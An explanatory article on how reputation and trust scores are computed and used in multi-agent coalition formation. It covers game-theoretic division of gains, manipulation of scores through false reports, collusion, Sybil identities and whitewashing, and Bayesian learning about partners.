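# Reputation scores in coalition formation and their resistance to strategic manipulation

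## Coalitions, reputation scores and the ways of manipulating them

In coalition formation, agents sort themselves into groups that act together and share what they gain. The agents may be people, firms, states or computer programs, and the groups may be research teams, coalition governments or sets of wireless devices that divide up a task. A reputation score is a number that summarises an agent's record, based on reports from others who have dealt with it. Auction sites such as eBay made these scores familiar to the public, and computer scientists have since built many models in which software agents use them to pick partners. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Trust Management Systems* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2013) describes the main purpose of such models as forming coalitions for long-term dealings among agents who may start as strangers. Agents have an incentive to distort these scores when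 they affect admission and pay.

### A coalition game with three agents

A coalition game consists of a set of agents and a value v(C) for every possible coalition C, which is the total payoff its members can obtain together. In *Computational Coalition Formation*, Elkind, Rahwan and Jennings give the example of three children who pool their money to buy ice cream. Charlie has $3, Marcie $4 and Pattie $5. A 500-gram pack costs $7, a 750-gram pack $9 and a 1,000-gram pack $11. The children care only about ice cream, so the value of a coalition is the number of grams it can buy.

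| Coalition | Money | Value v(C) |
|---|---|---|
| Any child alone | $3, $4 or $5 | 0 |
| Charlie and Marcie | $7 | 500 |
| Charlie and Pattie | $8 | 500 |
| Marcie and Pattie | $9 | 750 |
| All three | $12 | 1,000 |

A coalition structure divides all the agents into separate coalitions. If Marcie and Pattie buy together and leave Charlie out, the structure has two coalitions and yields 750 grams; if all three join, they get 1,000. Adding a member never hurts in this game. In other games, cooperation has drawbacks, such as an unreliable partner, and several smaller coalitions may do better than one large one. *Coalitional Game Theory for Communication Networks* (Saad, Han and colleagues, 2009) separates these two kinds of game.

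The children still have to divide the 1,000 grams. An equal split gives Marcie and Pattie about 667 grams between them, but they could buy 750 without Charlie, so they have a reason to leave. The core is the set of outcomes in which no group has such a reason, meaning that the members of every coalition C together receive at least v(C). In this game, Charlie gets at most 250 grams in any core outcome.

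The Shapley value gives each agent its marginal contribution, the amount it adds to the coalition's value by joining, averaged over every order in which the agents could arrive. Charlie adds nothing if he arrives first, 500 grams if second and 250 if last, for an average of 250. Marcie and Pattie each average 375.

The kernel balances bargaining power within each pair of agents. It compares the largest gain, or smallest loss, each agent could get by joining a coalition that excludes the other and giving its partners there what they already receive. A division lies in the kernel if, for every pair, these gains or losses are equal or the weaker agent already gets no more than it would alone. The Shapley division fails this test. Marcie could drop Charlie at no loss, since she and Pattie hold 750 grams and can buy 750 without him. Charlie would lose 125 grams by dropping Marcie, since he and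 Pattie hold 625 and could buy only 500 without her. Marcie can therefore press Charlie for a larger share. Their losses from dropping each other are equal when he has about 167 grams and the other two have about 417 each.

Stable divisions do not always exist. Suppose any two of three agents can earn 1, and all three together also earn only 1. However they split it, one agent gets at least a third, so the other two get at most two thirds and would gain by leaving to earn 1 on their own. No division is therefore stable, and the core is empty. The Shapley value exists in every game, but *The Complexity of Matching Games* (2022) points out that it can lie outside the core even when the core is not empty.

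In a hedonic game, each agent cares only about who is in its own coalition, and there is nothing to divide. Aziz and Savani (2016), in *Hedonic games*, describe three agents who all like pairs best and would rather be alone than in a group of three. Agent 1 prefers agent 2 as a partner, agent 2 prefers agent 3, and agent 3 prefers agent 1. Whichever pair forms, one of its members would rather be with the agent left out, who would accept, so no coalition structure is stable.

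### Hidden reliability, trust and reputation

So far, the value of each coalition has been given. Suppose now that Marcie can take only one partner and shares equally with whomever she picks. Charlie always brings his money. Pattie brings hers with probability p, her probability of success, which Marcie cannot observe. A coalition with Charlie is worth 500 grams and one with Pattie is worth 750p grams on average, so Marcie should choose Pattie only if p is above two thirds.

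Marcie has to decide before she finds out. Yu and colleagues note that agents in open systems come from any background, join and leave at will, and usually offer services whose quality nobody can preview. But she can form a trust value, her own estimate of p. This follows the sociologist Diego Gambetta's definition of trust as a subjective probability that another will perform an action on which one's welfare depends. Jøsang adopts this definition in *Trust and Reputation Systems* for what he calls reliability trust.

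Reputation, unlike trust, is what a community in general thinks of an agent. Jøsang illustrates the difference with the sentence "I trust you despite your bad reputation." The speaker has private knowledge, perhaps from direct dealings, and gives it more weight than the common opinion. Someone without such experience may have only the reports of others to rely on.

The decision also depends on the alternatives, not only on the trust value. Jøsang imagines people who refuse to climb down an old rope in a fire drill but would use it in a real fire, where their estimate of the rope is the same but the alternative is worse. Similarly, if Charlie is away, Marcie's alternative is no ice cream, so she should accept Pattie at any p above zero.

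### Two ways to compute a trust value

Suppose Marcie has dealt with Pattie twice, and Pattie paid both times. Other children report six dealings with Pattie, five of which went well. Pattie's whole record is seven successes in eight dealings.

Most of the models that Yu and colleagues survey take a weighted average of an agent's own experience, with a weight γ between 0 and 1, and the reports of others, with a weight of 1 − γ. Many papers simply set γ to 0.5, which gives Marcie a trust value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5/6, or about 0.92. Two direct dealings then count for as much as six dealings reported by others. Yu and colleagues think a fixed weight is generally a poor choice. They cite an experiment by Barber and Kim, which left out biased reports and found that reports gave an accurate picture sooner, while direct experience was more useful in the long run.

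Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, start from probability theory instead. Before any evidence arrives, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After r successes and s failures, the likelihood of each value is proportional to p^r × (1 − p)^s. This curve is a beta distribution, and its mean is

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2), or (successes + 1) / (trials + 2).

The formula gives 6/8 = 0.75 for the six reported dealings alone, and this can serve as Pattie's reputation score. Adding Marcie's own two successes raises it to 8/10 = 0.8, Marcie's trust value. The weighted average and the raw success rate of 0.875 are both higher, because the beta estimate pulls a short record towards one half. An agent with no record gets exactly one half. With 70 successes in 80 trials, the estimate would be 0.87, almost the raw rate.

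The formula also makes reports easy to pool, because the centre (the party that collects them) only has to add up the successes and failures. The sum is meaningful if the reports are independent and nobody's experience is counted twice. Jøsang therefore wants agents to pass on only first-hand experience. If they also passed on opinions shaped by other people's opinions, the same evidence would be counted again as new.

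A single reputation score doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Two successes in two trials give an estimate of 0.75, and so do 74 successes in 98. Some models therefore include a second figure for certainty. Yu and colleagues describe one by Wang and Singh, in which certainty rises with the amount of evidence and falls when the evidence conflicts.

### The loop and its weak points

Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru (2009), in *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, trace a common path through the systems they examine, from information about behaviour, through a calculation, to scores that users consult when they reward or penalise one another. With coalitions the path closes on itself:

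a coalition acts → someone judges its result → agents report → a centre or the agents themselves aggregate the reports into scores → agents choose partners by score → the new coalition acts

Manipulation is any act meant to move a score or a selection in one's favour without becoming more reliable. The main kinds enter the loop at different points:

- When the coalition acts, an agent can exploit a good record, earning trust by honest work and then cheating while the score is still high.
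- When agents report, one of them can file false reports, inventing failures for a rival or successes for a friend.
- Several distinct agents can collude at the same step and praise one another by agreement.
- When reports are added up, an agent can multiply its voice through Sybil identities, extra identities that it created and controls.
- When agents choose partners, one with a bad score can resort to whitewashing, which means dropping the old identity and returning under a new one.

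A few false reports can be enough to change who gets a place. If Charlie invents two failures by Pattie, Marcie's estimate of Pattie's reliability falls from 0.8 to 8/12, or two thirds, at which Marcie is indifferent between Pattie and Charlie. A third invented failure lowers it to 8/13, about 0.62, and Charlie gets the place even though Pattie is as reliable as before. Whitewashing would not help Pattie, since a newcomer starts at one half under the beta formula, but it would help an agent with more failures than successes.

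Manipulators also combine methods. Jøsang and Ismail recount how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by rating each other favourably and making honest sales first. The buyer grew suspicious and the sale fell through just before purchase.

The choice of what evidence to count closes some of these openings and widens others. A system that counts only praise is immune to invented failures, as Hoffman and colleagues observe, but it also leaves honest agents with no way to warn about a cheat. A system that counts only complaints puts a newcomer level with an agent who has behaved well for years, which makes whitewashing attractive. Sensitivity to complaints involves a similar trade: a score that drops quickly punishes cheats sooner and exposes honest agents more to slander. (The same survey covers attacks that stop the scores from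 being computed at all. Those are mostly a problem of network security.)

### Three requirements on a mechanism

A defence can try to detect manipulation or to make it unprofitable. The second approach belongs to mechanism design, and Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* presents this field as a branch of economics with an engineering perspective. The designer chooses rules for reports, selection and payments, and expects agents to do whatever serves them best under those rules. Three requirements recur, and a small example is enough to define them.

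A client has a job worth 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Two builders each privately know their own probability of success, 0.8 for one and 0.6 for the other. The example ignores the cost of labour. If the client pays a fixed fee to whichever builder claims the higher probability, both will claim 1. Under a different rule, the builder with the higher claim gets the job, receives 100 from the client if the job succeeds, and pays the client 100 times the *other* builder's claim whether or not it succeeds.

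With honest claims, the better builder wins, pays 60, and expects to gain 0.8 × 100 − 60 = 20. Exaggerating its claim would not lower the price, and understating it could only lose the builder the job. If the weaker builder claimed 0.9 to win, it would pay 80 for a job that brings it 60 on average. The rule is incentive-compatible, meaning that honest reporting is each builder's best choice, in this case whatever the other builder reports. Many mechanisms achieve only a weaker version, in which honesty is best if the others are honest too.

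The rule is also individually rational, meaning that no agent expects to lose by taking part. The losing builder pays nothing, the winner expects to gain 20, and the client ends up with 60 whether the job succeeds or fails. The winner can still lose 60 if the job fails, so the guarantee applies only to expected gains. The rule is budget-balanced because the three agents pay only one another, so the payments sum to zero.

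All of this works only if everyone can see whether the job succeeded. If only the client can tell, it can save 100 by reporting a success as a failure. A centre could remove this incentive by charging the client a fixed amount regardless of the result and covering the difference itself, but then the payments no longer balance. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that even with one buyer and one seller, each with a private valuation, no mechanism can in general meet all three requirements and also ensure that trade happens exactly when the buyer values the good more than the seller does.

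### Prediction before and after selection

Hoffman and colleagues measure the success of a reputation system by how accurately its scores predict the quality of future dealings. A researcher can test this on old records by checking, for example, whether agents with a score of 0.8 delivered about eight times in ten. A good result shows only that the score predicted behaviour under the conditions in which those records were made, and it may stop doing so once agents know that partners use it to choose.

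The statistical justification for the beta estimate assumes that each agent has a fixed probability of success and that the reports are independent observations. Selecting agents by their scores gives them a reason to break both assumptions, by behaving well only while they build the score and by reporting whatever improves their own chances of being chosen. Charlie, for example, had no motive to complain about Pattie until Marcie began to choose by the record.

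Much of the published testing cannot show how well reputation scores resist strategic manipulation. Yu and colleagues found that researchers had evaluated most trust models on simulated or synthetic data, often in environments of their own design, and that some models rely on the assumption that most reports are reliable. Such simulations test a score only against the kinds of lies its designer thought of, but an agent with money at stake will look for others.

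Selection by reputation can also improve behaviour, because agents who expect future partners to read their record have a reason to deliver. Jøsang counts this incentive among the chief benefits of reputation systems. If it works well enough, nearly all agents deliver and their scores cluster near the top. The scores then barely distinguish one agent from another, even though the coalitions perform better than before. Evaluations of a score that people use to choose partners should therefore consider how well the chosen coalitions perform as well as how accurate the score is.

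## How scores decide who joins a coalition and how its gains are divided

A client has a task worth 10 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and two contractors, B and C, could do it. The client's trust value is 0.8 for B, who would spend 2 on the work, and 0.7 for C, who would spend 1.5. The contractor bears this cost whether or not the task succeeds. A coalition with B therefore has an expected gain of 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6, and one with C has an expected gain of 0.7 × 10 − 1.5 = 5.5, so the client should choose B.

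Suppose the trust value for B is the average of three assessments, the client's own and those of two witnesses, and all three put B at 0.8. If one witness lies and reports 0.5, B's trust value falls to 0.7. The client's expected gain from B falls to 5, below the 5.5 it expects from C, so it chooses C. Any report below 0.65 would have had the same effect. If the original trust values were accurate, the client gains 0.5 less on average and B loses the job.

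The effect of the lie depends on how the client uses the score. If the client instead admitted every contractor scoring above 0.75, only B would qualify before the false report and nobody would after it. With a threshold of 0.6, both B and C would qualify with or without the lie. If the client ranked possible partners by trust alone, B and C would tie after the lie, whatever they cost. Researchers have built coalition models that use scores as a threshold for admission, as a preference between groups, or as a weight on a partner's expected contribution.

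### Admission thresholds

In *Coalition Formation through Motivation and Trust*, Griffiths and Luck (2003) use thresholds to form clans, which are medium-term coalitions of agents that trust one another and have similar aims. Each agent keeps a trust value for every other agent it knows, along with a measure of confidence that grows with experience. It considers starting a clan when, for example, it cannot find partners for its plans or too many of its joint tasks fail. It then invites the agents it trusts most, provided it is confident enough in those trust values. It ignores what they can do, because it cannot predict which of its future plans will need help.

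An agent uses trust to decide whom to invite to a clan, and its invitation lists the goals it pursues most often. The recipient decides whether to accept based on its motivation, considering how much those goals matter to it and whether it needs a clan. The recipient cannot check the list, so an inviter could name whatever goals it expects to appeal.

Slander is less of a danger in clans, because members tell one another who can do a job but do not share trust values. Griffiths and Luck excluded these values because agents differ in disposition. Optimists start with higher values and raise them faster after a success, so the same number can mean different things to different agents. The drawback is that each agent has to learn about others' reliability from its own dealings.

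In the simulations, clans reduced the number of failed interactions. Their effect on the number of successful ones depended on "kinship", a motivation that makes an agent value helping fellow members. Agents completed many more interactions successfully with clans than without them when kinship was strong, but fewer when it was weak, because reasoning about clans took time they could have spent acting. The agents chose fellow members by trust in both cases, so selection by trust was not enough to make clans worthwhile.

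A threshold can also be relative to the other members' scores. In *A Trust-Aware Mechanism for Cloud Federation Formation*, Mashayekhy, Nejad and Grosu form groups of cloud-computing providers by elimination. Their mechanism starts with all the providers, removes the one with the lowest reputation score, and recomputes the scores from the remaining members' ratings. It repeats these steps until the group can no longer do the job, then selects the group with the highest profit per member from those that could.

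They illustrate this with four providers and a program for which a user will pay 50. If all four took part, each would earn 5.5. Removing provider 1, which has the lowest score, raises this to 6.33, and then removing provider 4 raises it to 8.5, so providers 2 and 3 get the job. But provider 1 was also the cheapest. Given the example's costs and running times, providers 1 and 2 could have met the deadline at a cost of 22 and earned 14 each. The mechanism never considers this pair because it removes provider 1 in the first round. Provider 3 therefore earns its 8.5 because of provider 1's poor score, which comes from the providers' ratings of one another.

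Trust also does not measure what a newcomer would add to a group. *Expertise and Trust-based formation of effective coalitions* (Sen, Goswami and Airiau, 2006) studies providers that compete for clients and are each expert in one type of task. A group of these providers should prefer a newcomer whose expertise it lacks. In an example with ten providers and six types of task, two experts who help each other have an average error 20% lower than a provider working alone.

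The benefit of forming a pair depends on how clients respond. The analysis uses the ART testbed, a competition platform for comparing trust models, in which software agents appraise paintings. Under its client allocation rules, each member of the pair would attract only about 2.3% more clients than a lone provider. Sen and colleagues propose allocating clients in inverse proportion to error, which would raise the advantage to 25%. They assume that group members are honest. If some are not, the change would also give manipulators more to gain, since a place in a coalition would be worth much more.

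### Preferences between coalitions

An agent that can choose among existing coalitions has to turn its trust in individual members into a score for each group. Vassileva, Breban and Horsch, in *Agent Reasoning Mechanism for Long-term Coalitions Based on Decision Making and Trust*, compare three ways of doing so in a simulated online book market. Customers get a 5% discount from vendors in their own coalition, and vendors gain regular customers. Agents can join and leave at no cost. After each dealing, an agent updates its trust in the other party:

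new trust = d × old trust + (1 − d) × latest result

Trust starts at 0. In the simulation, d is 0.5, a good result counts as 0.2 and a bad one as −0.2. The agent can then add up its trust in a coalition's members, count the members in whom its trust is positive, or look only at the member it trusts most. The following made-up coalitions show how these rules can give different results.

| Coalition | Trust in each member | Sum | Members with positive trust | Highest trust |
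|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.15 | 3 | 0.05 |
| Y | 0.125, 0.125 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.125 |
| Z | 0.175, −0.05 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.175 |

An agent that chooses the coalition with the highest total reputation score joins Y, one that chooses the largest coalition joins X, and one that follows the most trusted member joins Z.

Vassileva and colleagues ran the market with 100 vendors, up to 10,000 customers and up to a million interactions. Counting brought customers the largest total discounts in most configurations and eventually merged the market into a single coalition. With 10,000 customers, 35 coalitions remained when agents followed the most trusted member and 93 when they used the sum. A single coalition produces larger discounts because it entitles every customer to a discount from every vendor, but it also means that no one is excluded for lack of trust.

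With these settings, trust always stays strictly between −0.2 and 0.2, so the latest result outweighs everything before it and alone decides whether trust is positive or negative. The winning rule therefore amounted to counting the members whose last dealing with the agent had gone well. The beta formula of Jøsang and Ismail, by contrast, gives the tenth result a weight of only one twelfth.

Trust can also supply the preferences in a hedonic game. *Towards trustworthy multi-cloud services communities* (Wahab, Bentahar and colleagues, 2016) applies this to web services that run in different companies' clouds and form communities without a central authority. It computes trust by a method designed to withstand collusion and gives newcomers a starting value based on endorsements. In experiments on a real dataset, the resulting communities contained fewer malicious services than those formed by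 three earlier models.

*A trust-based game theoretical model for cooperative intrusion detection in multi-cloud environments* (Abusitta, Bellaïche and Dagenais, 2018) gives an explicit formula for a similar game. Its agents are intrusion detection systems, programs that look for attacks on a network and consult one another about suspicious activity. An agent scores a coalition by multiplying the trust values it assigns to the members, so good members cannot make up for a bad one. For example, trust values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 have an average of 0.67 but a product of only 0.16. The agent leaves its coalition whenever another coalition, or working alone, has a higher product.

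No trust value in the formula exceeds 1, so adding a member can never raise the product and nearly always lowers it. Taken literally, the rule makes working alone the best choice for any agent that doesn't trust the others completely. To give agents a reason to join, the preference would also have to include the benefit of cooperation, which here is better detection of attacks.

*Exploring Indirect Reciprocity in Complex Networks using Coalitions and Rewiring*, by Peleteiro, Burguillo and Chong, uses a scoring rule that rewards larger coalitions. Agents decide whether to help strangers based on reputation scores between −5 and 5, and members of a coalition share what they know about these scores. A coalition's own score is the average score of its members times the natural logarithm of its size. A coalition of two with an average of 4 scores 2.8, while a coalition of twenty with an average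 of 1 scores 3.0. A large coalition can therefore outrank a small one whose members have much better scores. An agent with a poor score also lowers the average of a large coalition less.

In the game of Abusitta and colleagues, an agent can join any coalition it likes, and the members can respond only by leaving. The paper states that its algorithm reaches a coalition structure in which no agent gains by moving. Such a structure is guaranteed under the product rule alone, because everyone can stay alone, but not once agents place some value on having partners. A cheat whom everyone distrusts could then join a group of honest agents, who would leave and regroup elsewhere, and the cheat could follow them indefinitely. Requiring the members' consent would prevent this, but a false report could then keep an honest agent out.

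### Trust as a weight on value

Models based on preferences rank coalitions but don't determine what each member should be paid. If trust is part of a coalition's value, the same calculation can do both. *Cooperative Trust Games* (Mikulski, 2013) adds a benefit for each pair of members, multiplied by both agents' trust in each other, then subtracts each agent's exposure to harm from the other, multiplied by that agent's own trust. Suppose the benefit is 10 and each agent's exposure is 3. With complete trust, the pair is worth 10 − 6 = 4. If both trust values are 0.8, it is worth 6.4 − 4.8 = 1.6, and at 0.6 it is worth nothing. Trust must therefore exceed a threshold for the pair to have positive value, and that threshold depends on the benefit and the exposure.

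Blankenburg, Dash and colleagues developed a decentralised mechanism in *Trusted Kernel-Based Coalition Formation* (2005). Agents exchange information, form coalitions, pay one another and perform their tasks, then repeat the process with updated trust values.

Agent i's trust value for agent j is a function g of every agent's estimate of j's probability of success. In the simplest case g is a weighted sum, as in the example of B and C. Other trust models would also fit, as long as i's trust in j rises with i's own estimate of j. From these trust values the mechanism calculates each member's expected worth in a coalition:

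expected worth = sum of (trust in the performer × value of the task), over tasks the member requests − sum of the costs of tasks the member performs

The coalition's expected value is the sum of its members' expected worths. In a coalition with B, the client's expected worth is 0.8 × 10 = 8 and B's is −2, so the coalition's expected value is 6.

**Simultaneous disclosure.** The agents need one another's private information to calculate these values. An agent that saw the others' information first could adjust its own to its advantage. Each agent therefore encrypts its tasks, valuations, costs, reports and weighting function g, and sends them to all the others. It releases its key only after every other agent has confirmed receiving a full set of encrypted messages.

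Without the confirmations, C could send its encrypted figures to B but not to A, get B's key, and read B's figures before deciding what to tell A. An agent may still read the others' data before releasing its own key, but the confirmations ensure that it has already committed to its message for that round.

Every agent calculates the expected value of each possible coalition and looks for the coalition structure with the highest total. The agents then compare results and adopt the structure that most of them found, using a fixed ranking of agents to break ties. This is manageable only in small groups. Six agents can form 41 coalitions of at most three members, but thirty agents with no limit on size can form more than a billion. Blankenburg and colleagues believe that faster methods, which limit coalition size, would work equally well, but they leave this to further research.

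The agents divide each coalition's value according to the kernel, which balances what two members would lose by dropping each other. Blankenburg and colleagues chose the kernel because it always contains a solution. The core can be empty, and so can its counterpart in Bayesian coalition formation, where agents hold differing beliefs about their partners.

In the example, the client could replace B with C and keep up to 5.5, while B has no other client. The kernel therefore gives the client 5.75 and B only 0.25, so that each would lose 0.25 if they stopped working together. The client pays B 2.25, which covers B's cost of 2. After the false report about B, the client works with C instead and gets 5.25, while C gets 0.25.

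A false report can also raise B's payoff without changing who gets the job. Suppose a witness lowers its report on C, rather than B, by 0.3. C's trust value falls to 0.6, and the expected gain from working with C falls to 4.5. The client still chooses B, but the client's alternative is now worse, so B's payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.75. Under the kernel, B therefore has a reason to slander C even when B would get the job anyway.

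**Chained payments.** The agents still have to make the payments that the division requires. Suppose that in a coalition of three, P is due 3, Q is due 1 and R owes 4. R first sends Q an encrypted payment of 4, whose amount Q can check but which Q cannot spend without a key. Q then pays 3 to P, P confirms this to R, and R releases the key. Q has paid 3 and received 4, so it keeps the 1 it is due.

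If Q pays P too little, P tells R, who withholds the key. In longer chains, the next agent cuts its payment to the underpayer by the shortfall plus a penalty, so the underpayer ends up with what it was due minus the penalty. The proof that nobody gains by cheating considers one defector at a time, assuming all the others have followed the rules up to that point. It does not cover collusion between neighbours in the chain.

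All payments take place before any work begins, because a client that had already received its result might refuse to pay. But B, having already been paid its 2.25, could then save 2 by doing nothing. The main deterrent is the prospect of a lower trust value in later rounds, and Blankenburg and colleagues assume that agents look far enough ahead to care. Payments conditional on success would give B a more direct incentive to do the work.

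### How far "near incentive-compatibility" goes

Blankenburg and colleagues set out to prove what they call near incentive-compatibility, which means that agents cannot work out how to lie profitably, even though a profitable lie may exist. They don't claim full incentive-compatibility, which they say the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem rules out for a mechanism that is also budget-balanced and individually rational.

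The argument is most detailed for agents that misstate their own valuations or costs. An agent that exaggerates the value of a task by r raises the apparent value of its coalitions by up to r. It has to contribute this extra value itself, but the kernel usually passes some of it on to its partners. If the agent stays in the same coalition, it gains from the lie only if the lie also improves its alternatives to its partners, on average by at least as much as it raises the coalition's apparent value. The agent cannot tell whether this will happen before the keys arrive, because it doesn't yet know any coalition's value.

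In their proof, Blankenburg and colleagues treat a false report about another agent's reliability as a variant of the same problem. If an agent understates B's probability of success, every agent, including the liar, values the tasks that B performs less. They conclude that the liar cannot tell whether it will gain or lose.

The example of B and C suggests that this conclusion is too strong. Suppose the lying witness is C itself. Under the kernel, C gets half the amount by which its expected gain exceeds B's, or nothing if B's is higher. If B's expected gain is negative, it counts as zero, because the client would rather do without the task. A lower report on B can therefore raise C's payoff but can never reduce it. C needs to know only that B is its rival for this client and that it doesn't need B for anything else, not the client's valuation, B's cost or anyone else's reports.

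The argument is more convincing in a larger market where agents are both rivals and partners. If C also belonged to coalitions that relied on B's work, slandering B could reduce the value of those coalitions and C's own payoff, so C would need to know more before it could choose a profitable lie. But uncertainty about the result does not make honesty the best choice. An agent with a rough idea of the likely values could still estimate its average gain from lying, and the proof does not show that this gain is zero or negative.

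Repeated play weakens the argument further. The encryption hides each round's figures only until the agents release their keys, after which all of them can read one another's valuations, costs, reports and weighting functions. The protocol also requires each agent to calculate the value of every coalition. If the same agents meet again with similar tasks, any of them can rerun the calculation on the previous round's figures, try different false reports and use the most profitable one. For example, B would find that lowering its report on C by 0.3 triples its payoff if that report has a weight of one third.

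An agent could learn less if valuations and costs changed completely between rounds. It would still know the range of likely values, how much weight each agent gives to its reports, and which rivals had high trust values. Trust values persist between rounds because the mechanism is meant to learn them.

The mechanism also cannot avoid this problem by running only once, because trust values need many rounds to become accurate, and contractors who have already been paid deliver because they want future work. The payment protocol relies on repetition too. As Blankenburg and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that has received the correct payment in a single game has no reason to prefer confirming it to denying it. The mechanism therefore needs repetition to keep agents reliable, even though the argument for truthful reporting is strongest when they meet only once.

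The abstract of the 2005 paper states that agents "cannot manipulate the mechanism to their own benefit", which is more than the paper proves. In the summary of the dissertation *Coalition Formation among Rational Agents in Uncertain and Untrustworthy Environments*, Blankenburg (2013) makes the more cautious claim that the protocols "hamper successful deception". This is easier to defend because simultaneous disclosure prevents an agent from tailoring its figures to what others have revealed in the same round.

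### What the simulation tested

The simulation in the 2005 paper used six agents, with at most three in a coalition. In each of 200 rounds, every agent requested one task and could perform several. Valuations and costs were random numbers between 0 and 1 and could change from game to game. Each agent had a fixed probability of success, which the others had to learn from results and reports.

The agents settled on the best coalition structure after about 167 rounds. Their payoffs took longer, coming close to the correct values by round 200. Blankenburg and colleagues call this speed "at least reasonable", given that the agents faced a different game each time. They also compared ten samples of 200 games and found no significant differences between them, which suggests that the results were consistent.

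During learning, some payoffs jumped far from their correct values. Blankenburg and colleagues attribute these jumps partly to the kernel's sensitivity to small changes in trust. Here the changes came from ordinary learning errors, which shrank as evidence accumulated. A false report can cause a change of the same size, and the liar can choose its direction and repeat it in every round.

In the simulation as described, success depends on each agent's fixed reliability, and the other agents report their estimates honestly. The results therefore show that honest agents can learn whom to choose and how to divide the gains, but they provide no evidence on near incentive-compatibility. A test of that would have to let some agents study the figures disclosed in earlier rounds, search for the most profitable false reports and submit them. It could then compare their payoffs with what they would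 have earned by reporting honestly.

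## Judging individual members from a group's result

When a coalition does poor work, the client often doesn't know which members to rate badly. If two engineers write a program together and it fails, the client sees one failure but has two reputation scores to update. Someone has to decide how much of a joint result to count for or against each member. Blankenburg and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each task a single performer.

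### Sharing out a failure

Suppose reliable engineers deliver working code nine times in ten and unreliable ones five times in ten. A client is 90% sure that Ana is reliable and 50% sure that Ben is, so its trust values are 0.86 for Ana and 0.7 for Ben. Each writes half of a program that works only if both halves do, and the program fails.

The client uses Bayes' rule to compare how likely the failure was under each possibility. The program had a 1 − 0.9 × 0.86 = 0.226 chance of failing if Ben is reliable and a 1 − 0.5 × 0.86 = 0.57 chance if he is not. The client considered both equally likely beforehand, so the probability that Ben is reliable is now 0.226 / (0.226 + 0.57), or about 0.28. The same calculation lowers Ana's probability only from 0.90 to 0.84. The failure therefore counts mostly against Ben, although there is about a one in four chance that Ana alone was at fault.

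The failure also makes the two estimates dependent on each other. If the client later became certain that Ben was reliable, it would have more reason to suspect Ana, and its estimate for her would fall from 0.84 to 0.76. A system that stores only a separate number for each agent cannot represent this dependence.

A cruder method enters the group's result in every member's record. An unreliable agent whose partners are all reliable can then expect 45 successes in 100 jobs, which gives a beta score of 0.45. With partners like itself, it would score 0.25, so it can raise its score by choosing reliable partners. A reliable agent with unreliable partners also scores 0.45, so the score can't be used to distinguish it from the unreliable agent with reliable partners.

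Bayes' rule takes the partner into account, but a weak member can still benefit from a strong one. Suppose the job is to find a bug, and either engineer can do it alone. If Ben is unreliable and works alone, the client's probability that he is reliable falls from 0.5 to 0.40 on average after one job. If he works with Ana, it falls only to 0.49, because she would probably have found the bug anyway, so a success is weak evidence about him. In the program with two halves, however, a strong partner exposes Ben more than a weak one would, because the client has less reason to blame the partner for a failure.

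Group results give better evidence about individual members when agents change partners. If two agents always work together on jobs that need both, their results show only the product of their probabilities of success, and 0.9 × 0.5 is the same whichever agent is better. Suppose instead that three agents work in every possible pair. A and B succeed in 72% of their jobs, A and C in 63%, and B and C in 56%. A's probability of success is then √(0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56) = 0.9, which makes B's 0.8 and C's 0.7. This estimate requires many jobs and assumes that the probabilities are fixed and independent. It also requires agents to keep changing partners, which an unreliable agent with a strong partner has good reason to avoid.

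### Learning about partners by working with them

Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2004), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Coalition Formation under Uncertainty*, proposed a model in which agents learn about partners from the results of their coalitions. They developed it further in *Sequentially optimal repeated coalition formation under uncertainty* (2010). Each agent knows its own type, meaning its level of ability, but can only assign probabilities to the types of others. It also knows how likely each result is for any combination of types. In every round the agents form coalitions, choose projects, see their own coalition's result, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

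In one example, a good carpenter needs an electrician for a building project. An ambitious project brings in 1,000 if it succeeds, and a moderate one brings in 500. The chance of success depends on the electrician.

| Electrician's type | Ambitious project | Moderate project |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Medium | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Bad | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The carpenter thinks electrician 3 is good with probability 0.5, medium with 0.3 and bad with 0.2. An ambitious project with this partner has an expected value of 540, and a moderate one 415. They try the ambitious project and it fails. The carpenter's probabilities for electrician 3 become 0.22, 0.39 and 0.39, and the best project with this partner is now a moderate one worth about 391. After this one failure, electrician 2 is the more valuable partner, because the probabilities for electrician 2 are still 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which makes an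 ambitious project worth 430.

The carpenter knows her own ability, so she attributes the failure to the electrician or to bad luck. The electrician, who knows his own ability but not hers, may well blame her. Both can report honestly and still disagree, so a centre that collects their reports cannot treat the disagreement as proof that one of them is lying.

An agent that always picks the partner with the highest expected value may never discover a better one. Suppose a familiar partner is worth exactly 50 per job, while a newcomer is worth 80 with probability 0.4 and 20 with probability 0.6, for an average of 44. If one job revealed the newcomer's true worth, the agent would have a 0.4 chance of finding a partner who is better by 30, so this information is worth 0.4 × 30 = 12. Adding it to the newcomer's average gives 56, which is more than 50, so the agent should try the newcomer.

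Chalkiadakis and Boutilier call this method VPI, for value of perfect information. It overstates what the agent learns from a single job, since one result rarely reveals a partner's type, but it is simple to compute. It also gives agents without a record a chance to join coalitions that would exclude them if candidates were ranked by trust value alone.

### Stable agreements under differing beliefs

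Agents with different beliefs also disagree about what each coalition is worth. In this model they therefore agree on a project and on fractions of the reward instead of fixed sums. The Bayesian core is the set of agreements that no group would abandon, given what its members believe. In the weak version, an agreement is ruled out only if some group has an alternative under which every member expects, by its own beliefs, to do strictly better. In the strong version, an agreement is ruled out if even one agent expects to gain from an alternative and believes that its partners there would not lose.

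Like the ordinary core, the Bayesian core can be empty. The two are the same when everyone is certain of everyone else's type. In *Coalition Formation under Uncertainty*, Chalkiadakis, Markakis and Boutilier (2007) proved that if a game and all its subgames have non-empty Bayesian cores, bargaining has an equilibrium that leads to an agreement in the Bayesian core. They also gave an algorithm that decides whether the Bayesian core of a small game is empty.

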